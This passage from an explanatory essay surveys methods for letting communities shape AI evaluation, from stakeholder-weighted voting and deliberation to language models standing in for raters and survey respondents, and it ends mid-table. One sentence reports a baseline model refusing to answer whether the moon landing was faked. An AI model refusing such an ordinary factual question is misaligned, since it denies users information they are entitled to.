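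An AI evaluator could use the same method on a draft rubric before paying for thousands of ratings. Former helpline callers, for example, might quickly notice if the rubric gave no credit for asking whether the user was safe to talk.

### A food charity's algorithm

Panels produce comments, but some decisions need a rule that combines the views of several groups. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, built such a rule for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can use it. The charity's dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They often chose for convenience, and 20 per cent of the organisations received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, which meant deciding how far a volunteer should drive to reach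 a needier organisation.

The researchers recruited donors, volunteers and recipient organisations through the charity's email list, and included all the staff who oversaw the matching. In his lecture *Social Choice and AI*, Procaccia (2026), one of the project's researchers, lists three employees, six donors, eight recipients and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. He uses the project to teach "virtual democracy", in which a model of each person votes in that person's place.

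Earlier interviews with stakeholders had suggested which factors mattered, and the researchers selected eight, including travel time, the poverty rate in the area served and the time since an organisation's last donation. Each participant then saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get the donation. From these choices the researchers estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor, so that the model could score any possible match:

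score = (weight₁ × factor₁) + (weight₂ × factor₂) + … + (weight₈ × factor₈)

People are not perfectly consistent, so the method assumes that a person's judgement varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve centred on this score. The larger the gap between two options' scores, the more likely the person is to choose the higher-scoring one. The researchers chose the weights that best fitted the participant's answers.

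Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each factor. Of the 15 who completed all the individual sessions, ten preferred the model trained on their choices and five their own rule. One man rejected the trained model even though it predicted 90 per cent of his answers to new pairs, compared with 76 per cent for his own rule. He thought policy should come from principles, not from case-by-case decisions. One of the charity's employees found that she thought about driving times when comparing pairs, but about poverty and income when writing a rule. She chose the trained model because it seemed more realistic, but another method might have recorded her as caring mainly about need.

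For each donation, every model ranks all the eligible recipients. A Borda count then combines the rankings. If there are *m* recipients, first place earns *m* − 1 points and each place below earns one point fewer than the place above it. A dispatcher sees the 12 highest-scoring organisations and makes the final choice.

The researchers asked the participants how much say each group should have. All but one wanted the groups to have different weights, and the researchers averaged the answers to set each group's share of 100 votes.

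| Group | Models | Votes for the group | Votes per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

One employee's model therefore counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. Participants gave employees more weight mainly because the staff ran the operation and understood all of it. This is a reasonable argument, but it bases people's weight on their knowledge rather than on how much they stand to lose.

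Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had allocated over five months in 2018.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Gini index of inequality (0 = all equal, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

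In a simulation, the algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent it to poorer areas and shortened the drives. But the dispatchers' choices had depended partly on which places they remembered using recently, so almost any rule that took account of past donations would have improved on them. The researchers did not test an algorithm built by the staff alone, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from consulting the other groups.

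The consultation corrected the staff's belief that volunteers cared most about short drives. The volunteers' models varied, and some gave the recipients' needs equal weight. One employee concluded that she had mostly been hearing from the people who minded long drives. A charity can misjudge its own volunteers, so an evaluator should be careful about accepting its account of people it meets less often.

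Lee and colleagues did not ask the people who ate the food, though they planned to include them in later work. Staff of the recipient organisations, including one person from an animal shelter, answered for these clients, who had no votes and no say in how the votes were shared out. The researchers explain that the charity had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons, and that clients generally did not know how the food reached them. The privacy problem is real, but the pantries could have passed on an invitation. The second reason is weaker, because a person does not need to understand the deliveries to say whether a poorer neighbourhood should come before a nearer one.

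### How the weights can decide the result

Suppose a helpline is choosing among three chatbot replies to the woman in the Collective Intelligence Project's illustration. Reply A gives her the helpline's number. Reply B explains protection orders. Reply C first asks whether she is safe and what she wants to happen. The helpline surveys its service users, its staff and its funders. The service users rank the replies C, B, A, while the staff and the funders both rank them A, B, C. The helpline combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third.

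| Reply | Service users | Staff | Funders | Total with equal weights | Total with weights of 60, 20 and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

A wins with equal weights and C wins when service users have 60 per cent of the weight, although everyone's views are the same in both columns. Because the staff and funders agree, the result depends only on the service users' share of the weight. C wins if that share is above half, A wins if it is below half, and all three replies tie if it is exactly half.

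Even when every group has equal weight, the result depends on how the evaluator divides stakeholders into groups. If staff and funders count as one group, "the organisation", the service users have half the weight and the result is a tie. If the evaluator instead divides the service users into phone callers, people who text and former users, and all three groups rank the replies C, B, A, then C wins with six points to B's five and A's four.

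The survey records how people rank the replies, but it can't determine how much weight a service user should have compared with a funder. The evaluator could ask everyone that question too, as the food project did, but would then have to decide whose answers to average. If more funders than service users fill in the questionnaire, the funders will also have more influence over the weights.

A Borda count also has to pick a winner from the options on the ballot. If the service users found all three replies patronising, their rankings would not show it. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues more broadly that collecting and adding up individual preferences is not enough for people to govern an algorithm democratically. The food project is one of its examples.

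### Choosing the raters after the ratings are in

Most AI developers decide how much weight to give different people's opinions without noticing. They pay people to label examples and train on the majority's answer, so the largest group of labellers decides. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) argued that developers should choose these weights openly. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people. The dataset recorded each rater's gender, race, age, education and politics, whether they had children and how important religion was to them.

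The system learns to predict how each individual rater would score a new comment. The developer specifies the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the 12 predicted scores in each, and takes the median of those averages. A score of 1 or more counts as toxic.

Suppose the women's predicted scores for a comment average 1.4 and the men's average 0.8. A jury of six women and six men has an average score of 1.1, so the system labels the comment toxic. With three women and nine men, the average is 0.95 and the comment stays up. The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision, which shows a developer how much the decision depends on the choice of jurors.

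The predictions were better than those of a standard model that gives one answer for everybody. The average error for an individual's rating fell from 0.90 to 0.61 points, and for Black raters from 1.12 to 0.65. Gordon and colleagues then asked people who moderate online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original pool of raters, which was 74 per cent White, and they changed an average of 13.6 per cent of the decisions. The changed decisions tended to be on comments the original raters had disagreed about.

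This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The system only predicts what jurors would have said about the new comments, which they never saw. A developer can also choose only from the categories in the dataset. They can ask for a jury of women, but can ask for women with violent husbands only if somebody asked the raters about that when they signed up. Even with the standard categories, the researchers had to drop about 4 per cent of the seats the moderators requested because the dataset had too few people with the requested combination of traits.

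Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could leave out a relevant group on purpose, or fill a jury with racists and get a racist model. They recommend publishing the make-up of each jury so that stakeholders can challenge it, much as American lawyers can object when the other side removes a juror for an improper reason.

### Whether affected people should count for more

Many people would say that the people a system affects should have more influence over it than the general public. If the chatbot gives a bad reply to a woman whose husband hits her, she may end up in hospital, while most Indian adults lose nothing. Bondi and colleagues add that summing everyone's preferences easily favours the majority and leaves out groups that have long been ignored.

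The counterargument is that an evaluator who may set the weights can choose whichever constituency gives the desired answer. In the helpline example, an evaluator who prefers reply A can treat the staff and the funders as separate groups with equal votes, while one who prefers reply C can split the service users into several groups. Both could defend their method in a report without misstating any answers. An advantage of using the national electorate is that the evaluator did not invent it.

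Polling the whole country doesn't escape this danger, because counting everyone equally is also a choice of weights, and it gives almost no influence to a small group with a lot at stake. It is better to define the groups and fix the weights before anyone sees the answers, and then publish each group's results separately. The evaluator can also report the weight at which the winner changes. If readers know that C wins whenever service users have more than half the say, they can apply their own view of how much say service users should have. The groups will often agree on the first choice, in which case the weights won't affect which option wins.

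The public has a stronger claim when a system harms people who don't use it, as with Baum's self-driving car, where giving the passengers extra weight would make the problem worse. Taxpayers also have some claim when public money pays for a system, though a smaller one than the user's over how to word a reply to someone in danger.

Weighting stakeholders' votes is the wrong way to settle some disagreements. A man who reads his wife's messages has a large stake in whether a chatbot tells her how to stop him, but his wish to keep spying on her should count for nothing, however strong it is. He also has a legitimate interest in not being falsely accused, so an evaluator might want to hear from husbands about how a chatbot describes them. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participation by "public reason", principles that everyone could accept, but admit that they do not yet know how to set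 those limits ethically. An evaluator who surveys stakeholders about abuse still has to set such limits before adding up the votes.

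## Deliberation among community members and citizens

In deliberation, people hear information and one another's reasons before they judge, whereas they usually answer a survey alone and straight away. Organisers assume that the views of a few participants can represent what many people would think if they had heard the same reasons, and they don't claim to measure what the population thinks today.

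Whether a group represents its community is a separate question from whether its judgement is well informed. Suppose an evaluator in India picks twelve women at random from those whose husbands hit them. On the first morning they resemble the other women in that position. After a weekend with a lawyer, a counsellor and one another, they know things the others don't and may prefer a different chatbot reply. Deliberation is meant to inform them, but it also makes them less like the others. Twelve law students could hear the same reasons and reach an equally informed judgement, but it wouldn't be the women's judgement. To represent a community's considered view, a group has to start out like the rest of the community and then change as the rest would have changed.

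Nobody can observe what absent people would have concluded, but an organiser can indirectly test whether a group's conclusion represents theirs by drawing two groups from the same community and giving them the same information. If one group prefers the helpline number and the other the court order, at least one group's preference does not reflect what the community would think.

### Small groups that discuss a chatbot's replies

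In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) asked members of four historically marginalised groups in the United States what a chatbot should and should not say. The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, recruited 12 women, 11 African Americans, 12 Southeast Asians and nine people who identified as Latina, Latino or Latinx. They held two 90-minute online discussions for each group.

Participants discussed specific replies instead of general principles. Specialists in online abuse first listed ways speech demeans each group. The researchers then used one language model to provoke replies on those themes from another, and chose six to ten exchanges for each session. They wanted borderline cases, so they left out replies that were clearly harmless or very toxic. Participants rated each reply on a seven-point scale and gave their reasons in writing. They then discussed it with a professional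 moderator and rated it again.

In one exchange, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says the user would probably be eligible, then changes its answer when told that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years. One participant said the chatbot should have said it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried that such an answer might discourage a person from applying. A low rating would have shown that people disliked the reply, but not what was wrong with it.

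Two of the researchers independently turned the complaints and suggestions in their notes and the transcripts into rules. For example, a comment that a reply seemed "judgmental and mean" became a rule against being rude or judgemental. They merged similar rules and asked four outside experts to check the wording against what participants had said. The final list had 38 rules. The researchers sorted these into categories, along with the published rules for the chatbots Claude (Anthropic), Sparrow (DeepMind) and Llama 2 (Meta). The table shows the percentage of each list that falls into each main category. Some rules count in more than one category.

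| Category | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 | STELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | 30 | 38 | 73 | 11 |
| Honesty, especially about being a chatbot | 16 | 21 | 0 | 11 |
| Impartiality | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Helpfulness | 5 | 17 | 7 | 19 |
| Humility about what it knows | 5 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
| Factual accuracy | 2 | 8 | 7 | 11 |

The developers have since replaced all three models, but the comparison still shows what their rule-writers had overlooked. Participants wanted replies that gave several sides of a social question, cited sources and did not guess who the user was. The difference on harm is harder to interpret, because the researchers had removed the most toxic replies and people seldom ask for a rule against something they haven't seen. Claude's rules also covered risks to humanity's survival, which never came up in sessions about demeaning speech.

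A rule could enter the list without the group agreeing on it. One person's comment was enough, even if only one of the two researchers had noticed it. Bergman and colleagues did not ask participants to reach a consensus, so they do not describe the process as fully deliberative. They held two sessions with each community and used different exchanges in each, because the first session suggested themes for the second. This widened the coverage, but the two sessions could not show whether separate groups would reach the same conclusions.

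*CALMA* (Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gave participants more control over the material. In its pilot, 11 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and 15 professionals from India considered a chatbot that helps secondary-school pupils with history. They practised the method on an unrelated subject, then talked to the chatbot about any history they liked. They labelled the qualities they noticed in its replies and grouped the labels. Finally, they met to agree on which qualities an evaluator should score.

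The MIT students all labelled the same account of Thanksgiving, and their labels ranged from "factual" and "dry" to "racially biased". Both groups often wrote "bias", so counting labels would not have shown that the Indian group was mostly concerned with religious and colonial bias and the MIT group with race and cultural framing.

Both groups wanted the chatbot to give its sources, show empathy and adjust to the user's reading level. The Indian group also wanted it to notice when a question rested on a false premise, and to avoid telling users how to think. Results like these are already close to a rubric, so researchers have fewer chances to change their meaning. The Indian group listed 11 qualities and the MIT group six, but the Indian list may be longer because the group lacked time to merge items. Its 12 members met online and lost time to technical problems, which left less time for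 each person to speak. The MIT group had only six students and met in person. Some of the Indian participants blamed the lack of consensus on the short time, and others blamed their own inflexibility.

Soni and colleagues did not choose either group to be representative, and they recommend that future projects recruit people such as teachers and pupils. They also warn that group discussions can reproduce the power relations of wider society. Men were over-represented in both groups. In "Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation" (2012), the political scientists Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and Lee Shaker found that women in experimental discussion groups had less voice and authority than men. The gap disappeared in groups with few women that had to decide unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority.

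An organiser can reduce the influence of confident speakers by changing who takes part in each discussion and how participants decide. Bergman and colleagues met each community separately and had the moderator share out speaking time. In both projects, participants gave their final ratings individually after the discussion, so someone who had lost an argument, or stayed out of it, could still disagree.

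### Who writes the briefing

Most people need some explanation before they can judge an unfamiliar system, and whoever explains it can influence what they think. *How to manage AI risks*, by the British research foundation Nesta, describes two workshops with 24 residents of Antakya, a city in southern Türkiye that earthquakes devastated in early 2023. The residents considered a Red Cross tool that finds damaged buildings in satellite images. Nesta wanted to know whether communities' judgements could form part of a safety label for humanitarian AI.

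The briefing consisted of short animations about how people assess damage now, how the tool works, what it gets wrong and how humanitarian organisations could reduce the risks. Between the animations, a local facilitator led discussions, experts answered questions and residents voted in polls. Residents weighed faster and safer assessments against the danger that the tool would underestimate the damage and aid would go to the wrong places.

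Nesta reports that 92 per cent were positive about using the tool, which would be 22 of the 24 residents. Their top priorities for safeguards were staff training and continued monitoring of the tool's effects. The residents compared the tool with what had happened after the earthquake, whereas someone who had only read about it might have compared it with a perfect surveyor. One participant pointed out that people who have lived through such a disaster may make less accurate assessments.

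The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence. Nesta wrote the briefing, ran the polls and published the results, and it hoped to show that communities would not simply refuse AI. It described the tool's limitations, but it gives no figure for what residents thought before they saw the animations, so readers can't tell how much the briefing changed their views. A critic of the tool could have checked the animations beforehand, or made one of them.

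Nesta also doesn't explain how it recruited the 24 residents, though it calls them a diverse group. People who agree to attend a workshop on AI may be more curious about it than their neighbours. Residents who left the city after the earthquake had a stake in the damage assessments too. These objections matter less for the residents' advice on safeguards, which humanitarian organisations can judge on its merits.

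The residents' recommendation was clear but not binding. The organisations Nesta spoke to agreed that accountability to communities was important, but they did not expect to sign up to the label without strong backing from donors, or pilots led by the big humanitarian bodies.

### Voting on other people's statements

Huang and colleagues consulted far more people in Collective Constitutional AI, but the participants never talked to one another. The 1,002 American adults voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements through Polis, an online platform. The researchers acknowledge that deliberation might have produced a more reflective result.

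The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Most of the reasons for removal were ordinary, such as duplication, nonsense or hate. The researchers also removed requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as a request that the AI report illegal activity. Removing these made sense for training, but a developer can still learn from them what people want, and the researchers could have kept them in a separate list.

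Polis then sorts the participants by how they voted:

1. It turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, for instance 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
2. A technique called principal components analysis reduces each row to two coordinates, which places people who voted alike near each other on a map.
3. A clustering method called k-means divides the map into groups, and in this project it found two.

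Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which is the estimated share of each group that agrees, multiplied together:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

Suppose group A has 65 per cent of the participants and group B has 35 per cent. If everyone in A and 60 per cent of B agree with a statement, it has 86 per cent support overall but scores only 0.60. If 85 per cent of A and 86 per cent of B agree with a second statement, it has slightly less support overall but scores 0.73. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second would have passed.

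*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants choose would govern everyone. The scoring addresses this objection for a minority large enough to form its own group on the map, but does little for a smaller one. If 20 of the 350 people in group B belong to one community and all vote against a statement, but 91 per cent of the other 330 agree with it, agreement in the group is still 86 per cent and the statement passes. Statistical grouping finds the main divisions among participants, so an evaluator who cares about a particular community has to look at its votes separately. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for any group.

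The estimates are also rough, despite the large number of votes, because the votes were spread across 275 statements. An average participant voted on about 38 of them, so each statement received about 140 votes. If a third of those came from the smaller group, an estimate of 85 per cent support in that group would have a margin of error of around ten percentage points. Some statements just above the cut-off could easily have changed places with some just below it.

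### From the public's statements to a trained model

The researchers went down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, to give the training the best chance of working. Three people merged overlapping statements, and the team reworded the results as instructions that began "Choose the response that". For example, two participants wanted the AI to ask clarifying questions, so the team wrote a principle favouring responses that do this when a question is unclear. The organisations in the Samiksha project had also wanted clarifying questions.

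About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, clear answers and the needs of people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. STELA's groups, which used a very different format, had also asked for impartiality. This makes it more likely that many Americans want impartiality and that neither method produced the result by accident.

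Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and human raters noticed little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

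The public's model scored two to three points lower for every political group on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with Americans' opinions. The researchers think it declined to give political opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality. A developer who judged the model by how closely it matched public opinion would then have marked it down for doing what the public wanted.

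These results show that changing the constitution changed the model, but they do not show that the model follows each of the public's principles. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows specific principles. Some would be hard to check, such as the principle of choosing the response with "the most good qualities", which gives a judge almost no criteria to apply.

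The instructions told participants that they would play a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. Anthropic built the model as an experiment and had no obligation to release it or adopt the principles. According to its model card for Claude 3 (2024), the company added a principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. It could also have published the public's principles that it did not adopt, with its reasons.

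### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue that statements on Polis are too vague to guide a chatbot. Two people can agree that an AI should be honest and still want completely different replies. Their alternative, Moral Graph Elicitation, is to ask people what they pay attention to when they make a choice.

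Five hundred Americans took part, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. The language model GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 asked about choices they had made or people they admired. It summarised the result on a "values card", which had a title and a short list of things to look for. One item was whether the chatbot could help the girl find people with more life experience to give her perspective.

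Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a person moved from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. If most agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two cards. After 500 people had taken part, the map had 85 values and 100 arrows.

They used PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages, to choose the winning cards. Each card passes on some of its score to the cards that participants judged wiser. Suppose participants say that helping the woman in India decide what she wants is wiser than explaining the law to her, and that first checking whether she can talk safely is wiser still. Both comparisons raise the score of the card about safety, even if nobody compared it directly with the card about the law.

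Klingefjord and colleagues wanted a method that could find expertise without naming the experts in advance. They identified 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value was "informed autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent of them, or about 13. As more people took part, this value rose in the PageRank results but fell slightly in a simple vote count. This is promising, but it concerns one value on one question, and most of the 60 conversations produced a different value.

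Participants also liked the process. Eighty-nine per cent thought their own value had been placed fairly on the map, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The process scored better on such questions than two Polis exercises that the researchers ran for comparison. One of these repeated Anthropic's process with a new sample. It could have shown whether the same principles emerged again, but the researchers used it to compare how participants felt.

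Much of the agreement may come from the way the method defines a value. A person who starts with "Abortion is murder" and ends with a card about wise mentors has described how to advise the girl, but probably still believes she should not have an abortion. Under the method, that belief counts as ideology and is left off the map. The stories are another weakness, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. The researchers accept that a convincing story might sway people. They could have tested this by showing some participants a story in which the person moved in the opposite direction. They had not yet trained a model on the map, so the paper does not show whether users would prefer such a model.

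### Communities that wrote their own constitutions

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran the public consultation with Anthropic, has since developed the idea in two ways. One is Global Dialogues, a series in which roughly a thousand people from dozens of countries answer questions about AI, write opinions in their own words and vote on other people's. Unlike in an ordinary poll, participants see what others think, but they have no real discussion. The worldwide sample is useful for comparing countries but, like most surveys, includes too few people from small communities to show what those communities want.

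The other is a set of tools with which a community can write a constitution, or set of rules, for its own chatbot. Members propose principles and vote on them in Polis, and software keeps those with high support in every opinion group. The chatbot then checks a draft of each reply against the constitution and revises it before the user sees it, which avoids training a new model. CIP's *Community Models* describes how three communities used the tools: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and people returning to society after long prison sentences.

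The former prisoners' constitution was the most distinctive. Therapists who work for a parole department can pass on what a client tells them, so advice that is harmless for most people could send a former prisoner back to jail. The group wanted the chatbot always to recommend talking to a lawyer before a parole officer. CIP thinks a panel of outside experts probably would not have suggested this rule. The rule is also specific enough to score a chatbot against, unlike a principle about being respectful.

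All three communities finished their constitutions, but many members hardly used the chatbots. CIP concludes that a shared constitution is of little use to someone who can tell an ordinary chatbot what she wants. It expects the approach to be more useful for systems that people cannot adjust, such as a hospital's triage software or a court's case-management tool. CIP's explanation is plausible, though the communities may also have found the chatbots worse or harder to reach than the ones they already had. CIP says that it should have planned how to distribute them.

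CIP also found that people tend to propose abstract values before they identify concrete needs, and suggests starting with questions that existing chatbots get wrong. This fits the other projects' experience. STELA's participants read a bad reply and explained what was wrong with it. The public on Polis voted on general statements and agreed easily, sometimes on statements with very little content.

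### Whether discussion changes people's minds

A survey is cheaper than deliberation, and would be enough if deliberation didn't change people's opinions. The political scientist James Fishkin devised deliberative polling in 1988 to measure that change. Organisers poll a random sample of people, give them balanced briefing material, and bring them together to discuss the issues in small groups and question experts. The organisers then ask the same poll questions again.

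One of the largest American examples took place in 2019, when more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend in Texas discussing immigration, health care and other national issues. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported the results in "Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?" (2021). A comparison group answered the same questions without attending, which helped to rule out the news as an explanation for any change. Republicans and Democrats who attended moved closer together on many policies and came to dislike each other less. For example, support among these Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to enter legally fell from roughly 80 to 40 per cent.

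With changes that large, a survey and a deliberation can give an evaluator different answers to the same question. The later answer isn't necessarily better. The weekend combined information, discussion and time among polite strangers, and the comparison does not separate their effects. An evaluator could give one group the briefing alone and another the briefing followed by discussion. If their answers matched, future participants could just read the briefing at home, which would be cheaper and would prevent confident speakers from dominating the others.

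Meta used deliberative polling in 2023 to ask more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should behave. People may have weaker opinions on that subject than on immigration, so the briefing is likely to matter even more.

### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly goes further by asking its members to agree on recommendations. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw a panel from those who accept so that it is balanced by characteristics such as age, sex and region. This stops campaign groups from filling the panel with their supporters, but it only partly solves self-selection, because most people invited don't accept and the draw can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. Paying members and providing childcare help to include people who couldn't otherwise spare the time.

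Voters in Ireland and Ontario later decided questions that an assembly had considered, and only in Ireland did they agree with the assembly. In 2017, 64 per cent of the members of Ireland's assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons, and the following year 66 per cent of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. In Ontario, an assembly voted by 94 to 8 for a new electoral system, and in 2007 about 63 per cent of voters rejected it. Most voters had not spent months studying the question, so neither result settles whether the public would have agreed with the assembly if they had. The Ontario vote shows that the public may reject a conclusion even when people like them reached it after careful study.

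At least one assembly on AI has published its conclusions. During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, 60 residents chosen by lot met over three weekends to discuss the technology's future in the EU, and they reported in spring 2024. They addressed governments, so their conclusions are more useful for deciding where AI should be used than for scoring a chatbot's reply.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and worldwide citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026 it launched a white paper and published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations forum unrelated to CIP's series. In September it was holding workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities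 that want to run their own assemblies.

A toolkit can improve the discussion, but it can't make anyone act on the result. Ireland's parliament addressed this when it set up the assembly by requiring the government to respond to each recommendation. An AI developer could promise to do the same before inviting anyone to take part. It could still refuse a recommendation, but participants would know that it had to explain why.

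## Language models standing in for people

A citizens' assembly has room for perhaps 200 people, and surveys and rating exercises cost more with each extra participant. To get around these limits, organisers often give part of the work to a language model. The model may rate a chatbot's replies in place of human raters, answer a survey in place of respondents, or summarise what people said so that nobody has to read it all.

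The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as chatbots are added. The Samiksha pilot compared three chatbots, which took three comparisons for each of its 810 questions, or 2,430 in all. Comparing 50 chatbots would take 1,225 comparisons per question, or nearly a million in all. At the pilot's rate of 20 rupees per evaluation task, that would cost almost 20 million rupees. Comparing only a sample of the pairs would reduce the work, but Hamna and colleagues still expect to need some automation to test tens or hundreds of models in many languages.

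Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, argue for using models to prompt reflection, sort contributions and moderate discussion, because each extra participant then costs very little. They want people to keep making the judgements, but this is hard to maintain because sorting and condensing a thousand comments requires judging which of them matter.

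### Models as raters

Hamna and colleagues gave two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, the same rating and comparison tasks as Samiksha's data workers. Sarvam-M was also one of the chatbots under test, so the researchers could check whether it favoured its own replies.

The models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.13 with the workers'. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relationship. At 0.13, a model and a worker would agree on which of two random replies was better about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. The two models' scores had a correlation of about 0.40 with each other, which corresponds to agreement about 63 per cent of the time. Both percentages are rough because they assume bell-shaped scores, and the pilot used a three-point scale.

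Disagreement among the workers could explain part of the low correlation of 0.13, because no model can match two workers who often score the same reply differently. The highest correlation a model can reach with one worker's scores is roughly the square root of the correlation between two workers' scores. If that were 0.30, a model could reach at most about 0.55, which is still far above 0.13. Disagreement could explain the whole gap only if the correlation between workers were about 0.02, which would mean that they had almost no shared idea of a good reply.

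The results for individual criteria also suggest that the workers' uncertainty was not the main cause. The models agreed with the workers most on accuracy, the criterion the workers felt least sure about, with correlations of 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Sarvam-M. The correlations were lowest on helpfulness and relevance, at 0.09 and 0.02.

A more likely cause is that both models gave almost every reply close to full marks. The workers' scores varied about four times as much, relative to their average. Hamna and colleagues report that the workers marked replies down for missing information, small factual errors and poor use of their language, problems the models tended to overlook.

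Despite this, the models' average scores generally ranked the three chatbots in the same order as the workers' did. Averaging over hundreds of replies can reveal a difference that is barely visible in single scores. The agreement is still weak evidence, because a random ranking of three chatbots would match the workers' one time in six. In the pairwise comparisons, the workers preferred Qwen3 and GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M itself preferred Qwen3 according to the paper's text, but according to the caption of one chart, both models favoured Sarvam-M.

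Hamna and colleagues conclude that models can't replace human raters in this setting. They suggest that models do most of the ranking and people check the most important or risky cases. This would work only if the evaluator could identify those cases, and a model that gives full marks to an answer with a missing warning will not flag it. People should therefore also check a random sample of the replies that the model scored highly.

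Tests with newer models have had mixed results. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed models one person's opinion and a summary of many people's opinions, then asked them to rate the summary as that person had. No correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.4, and the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged only about 0.20. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on 3,600 people's judgements reached about 0.48, though it had the advantage of usually having seen other people's ratings of the same summary during training. It could not have done so well if the raters had nothing in common, so noise in the ratings does not fully explain the other models' low correlations either.

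Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, report a strong correlation between experts' preferences and the combined verdicts of GPT-5-nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 200 examples from online communities. They asked each model three times and varied the order of the replies, which gave nine verdicts per comparison. Combining verdicts removes some random error, which may explain the better result as much as the newer models do. The experts were also standing in for the members of the communities they knew about.

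### Simulated respondents

A simulated respondent is a language model with instructions to answer as a particular kind of person. Wu, Han and Ren (2025), in *What AI Speaks for Your Community*, used 1,000 of them to poll Taylor County, Texas, about a hypothetical data centre:

1. They took census figures for the county on 12 characteristics, such as age, income, education and housing.
2. The figures covered one characteristic at a time, so the researchers estimated how the characteristics combine. Their method, iterative proportional fitting, repeatedly adjusts a table of combinations until its totals match the census.
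3. They drew 1,000 profiles from the table and checked them against the census.
4. They gave the model a description of the county and the project, followed by one profile at a time and 13 questions.

Profiles can match every census total and still describe an unrealistic mix of people. Suppose 60 per cent of residents own their home and 30 per cent have a degree. If the table starts with no information about how the two are related, 18 per cent of the profiles will be homeowners with degrees (0.6 × 0.3). The true share could be anything from 0 to 30 per cent without changing either total.

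The researchers polled 4,000 simulated residents in all, using three models and adding a second county. This cost $36.20, or less than a cent per resident. They compared the results with a national poll of real voters by Heatmap News.

| | For | Neutral | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor County, Texas (simulated, GPT-5) | 44% | 54% | 2% |
| Loudoun County, Virginia (simulated, GPT-5) | 10% | 75% | 15% |
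| United States (real voters) | 44% | not offered | 42% |

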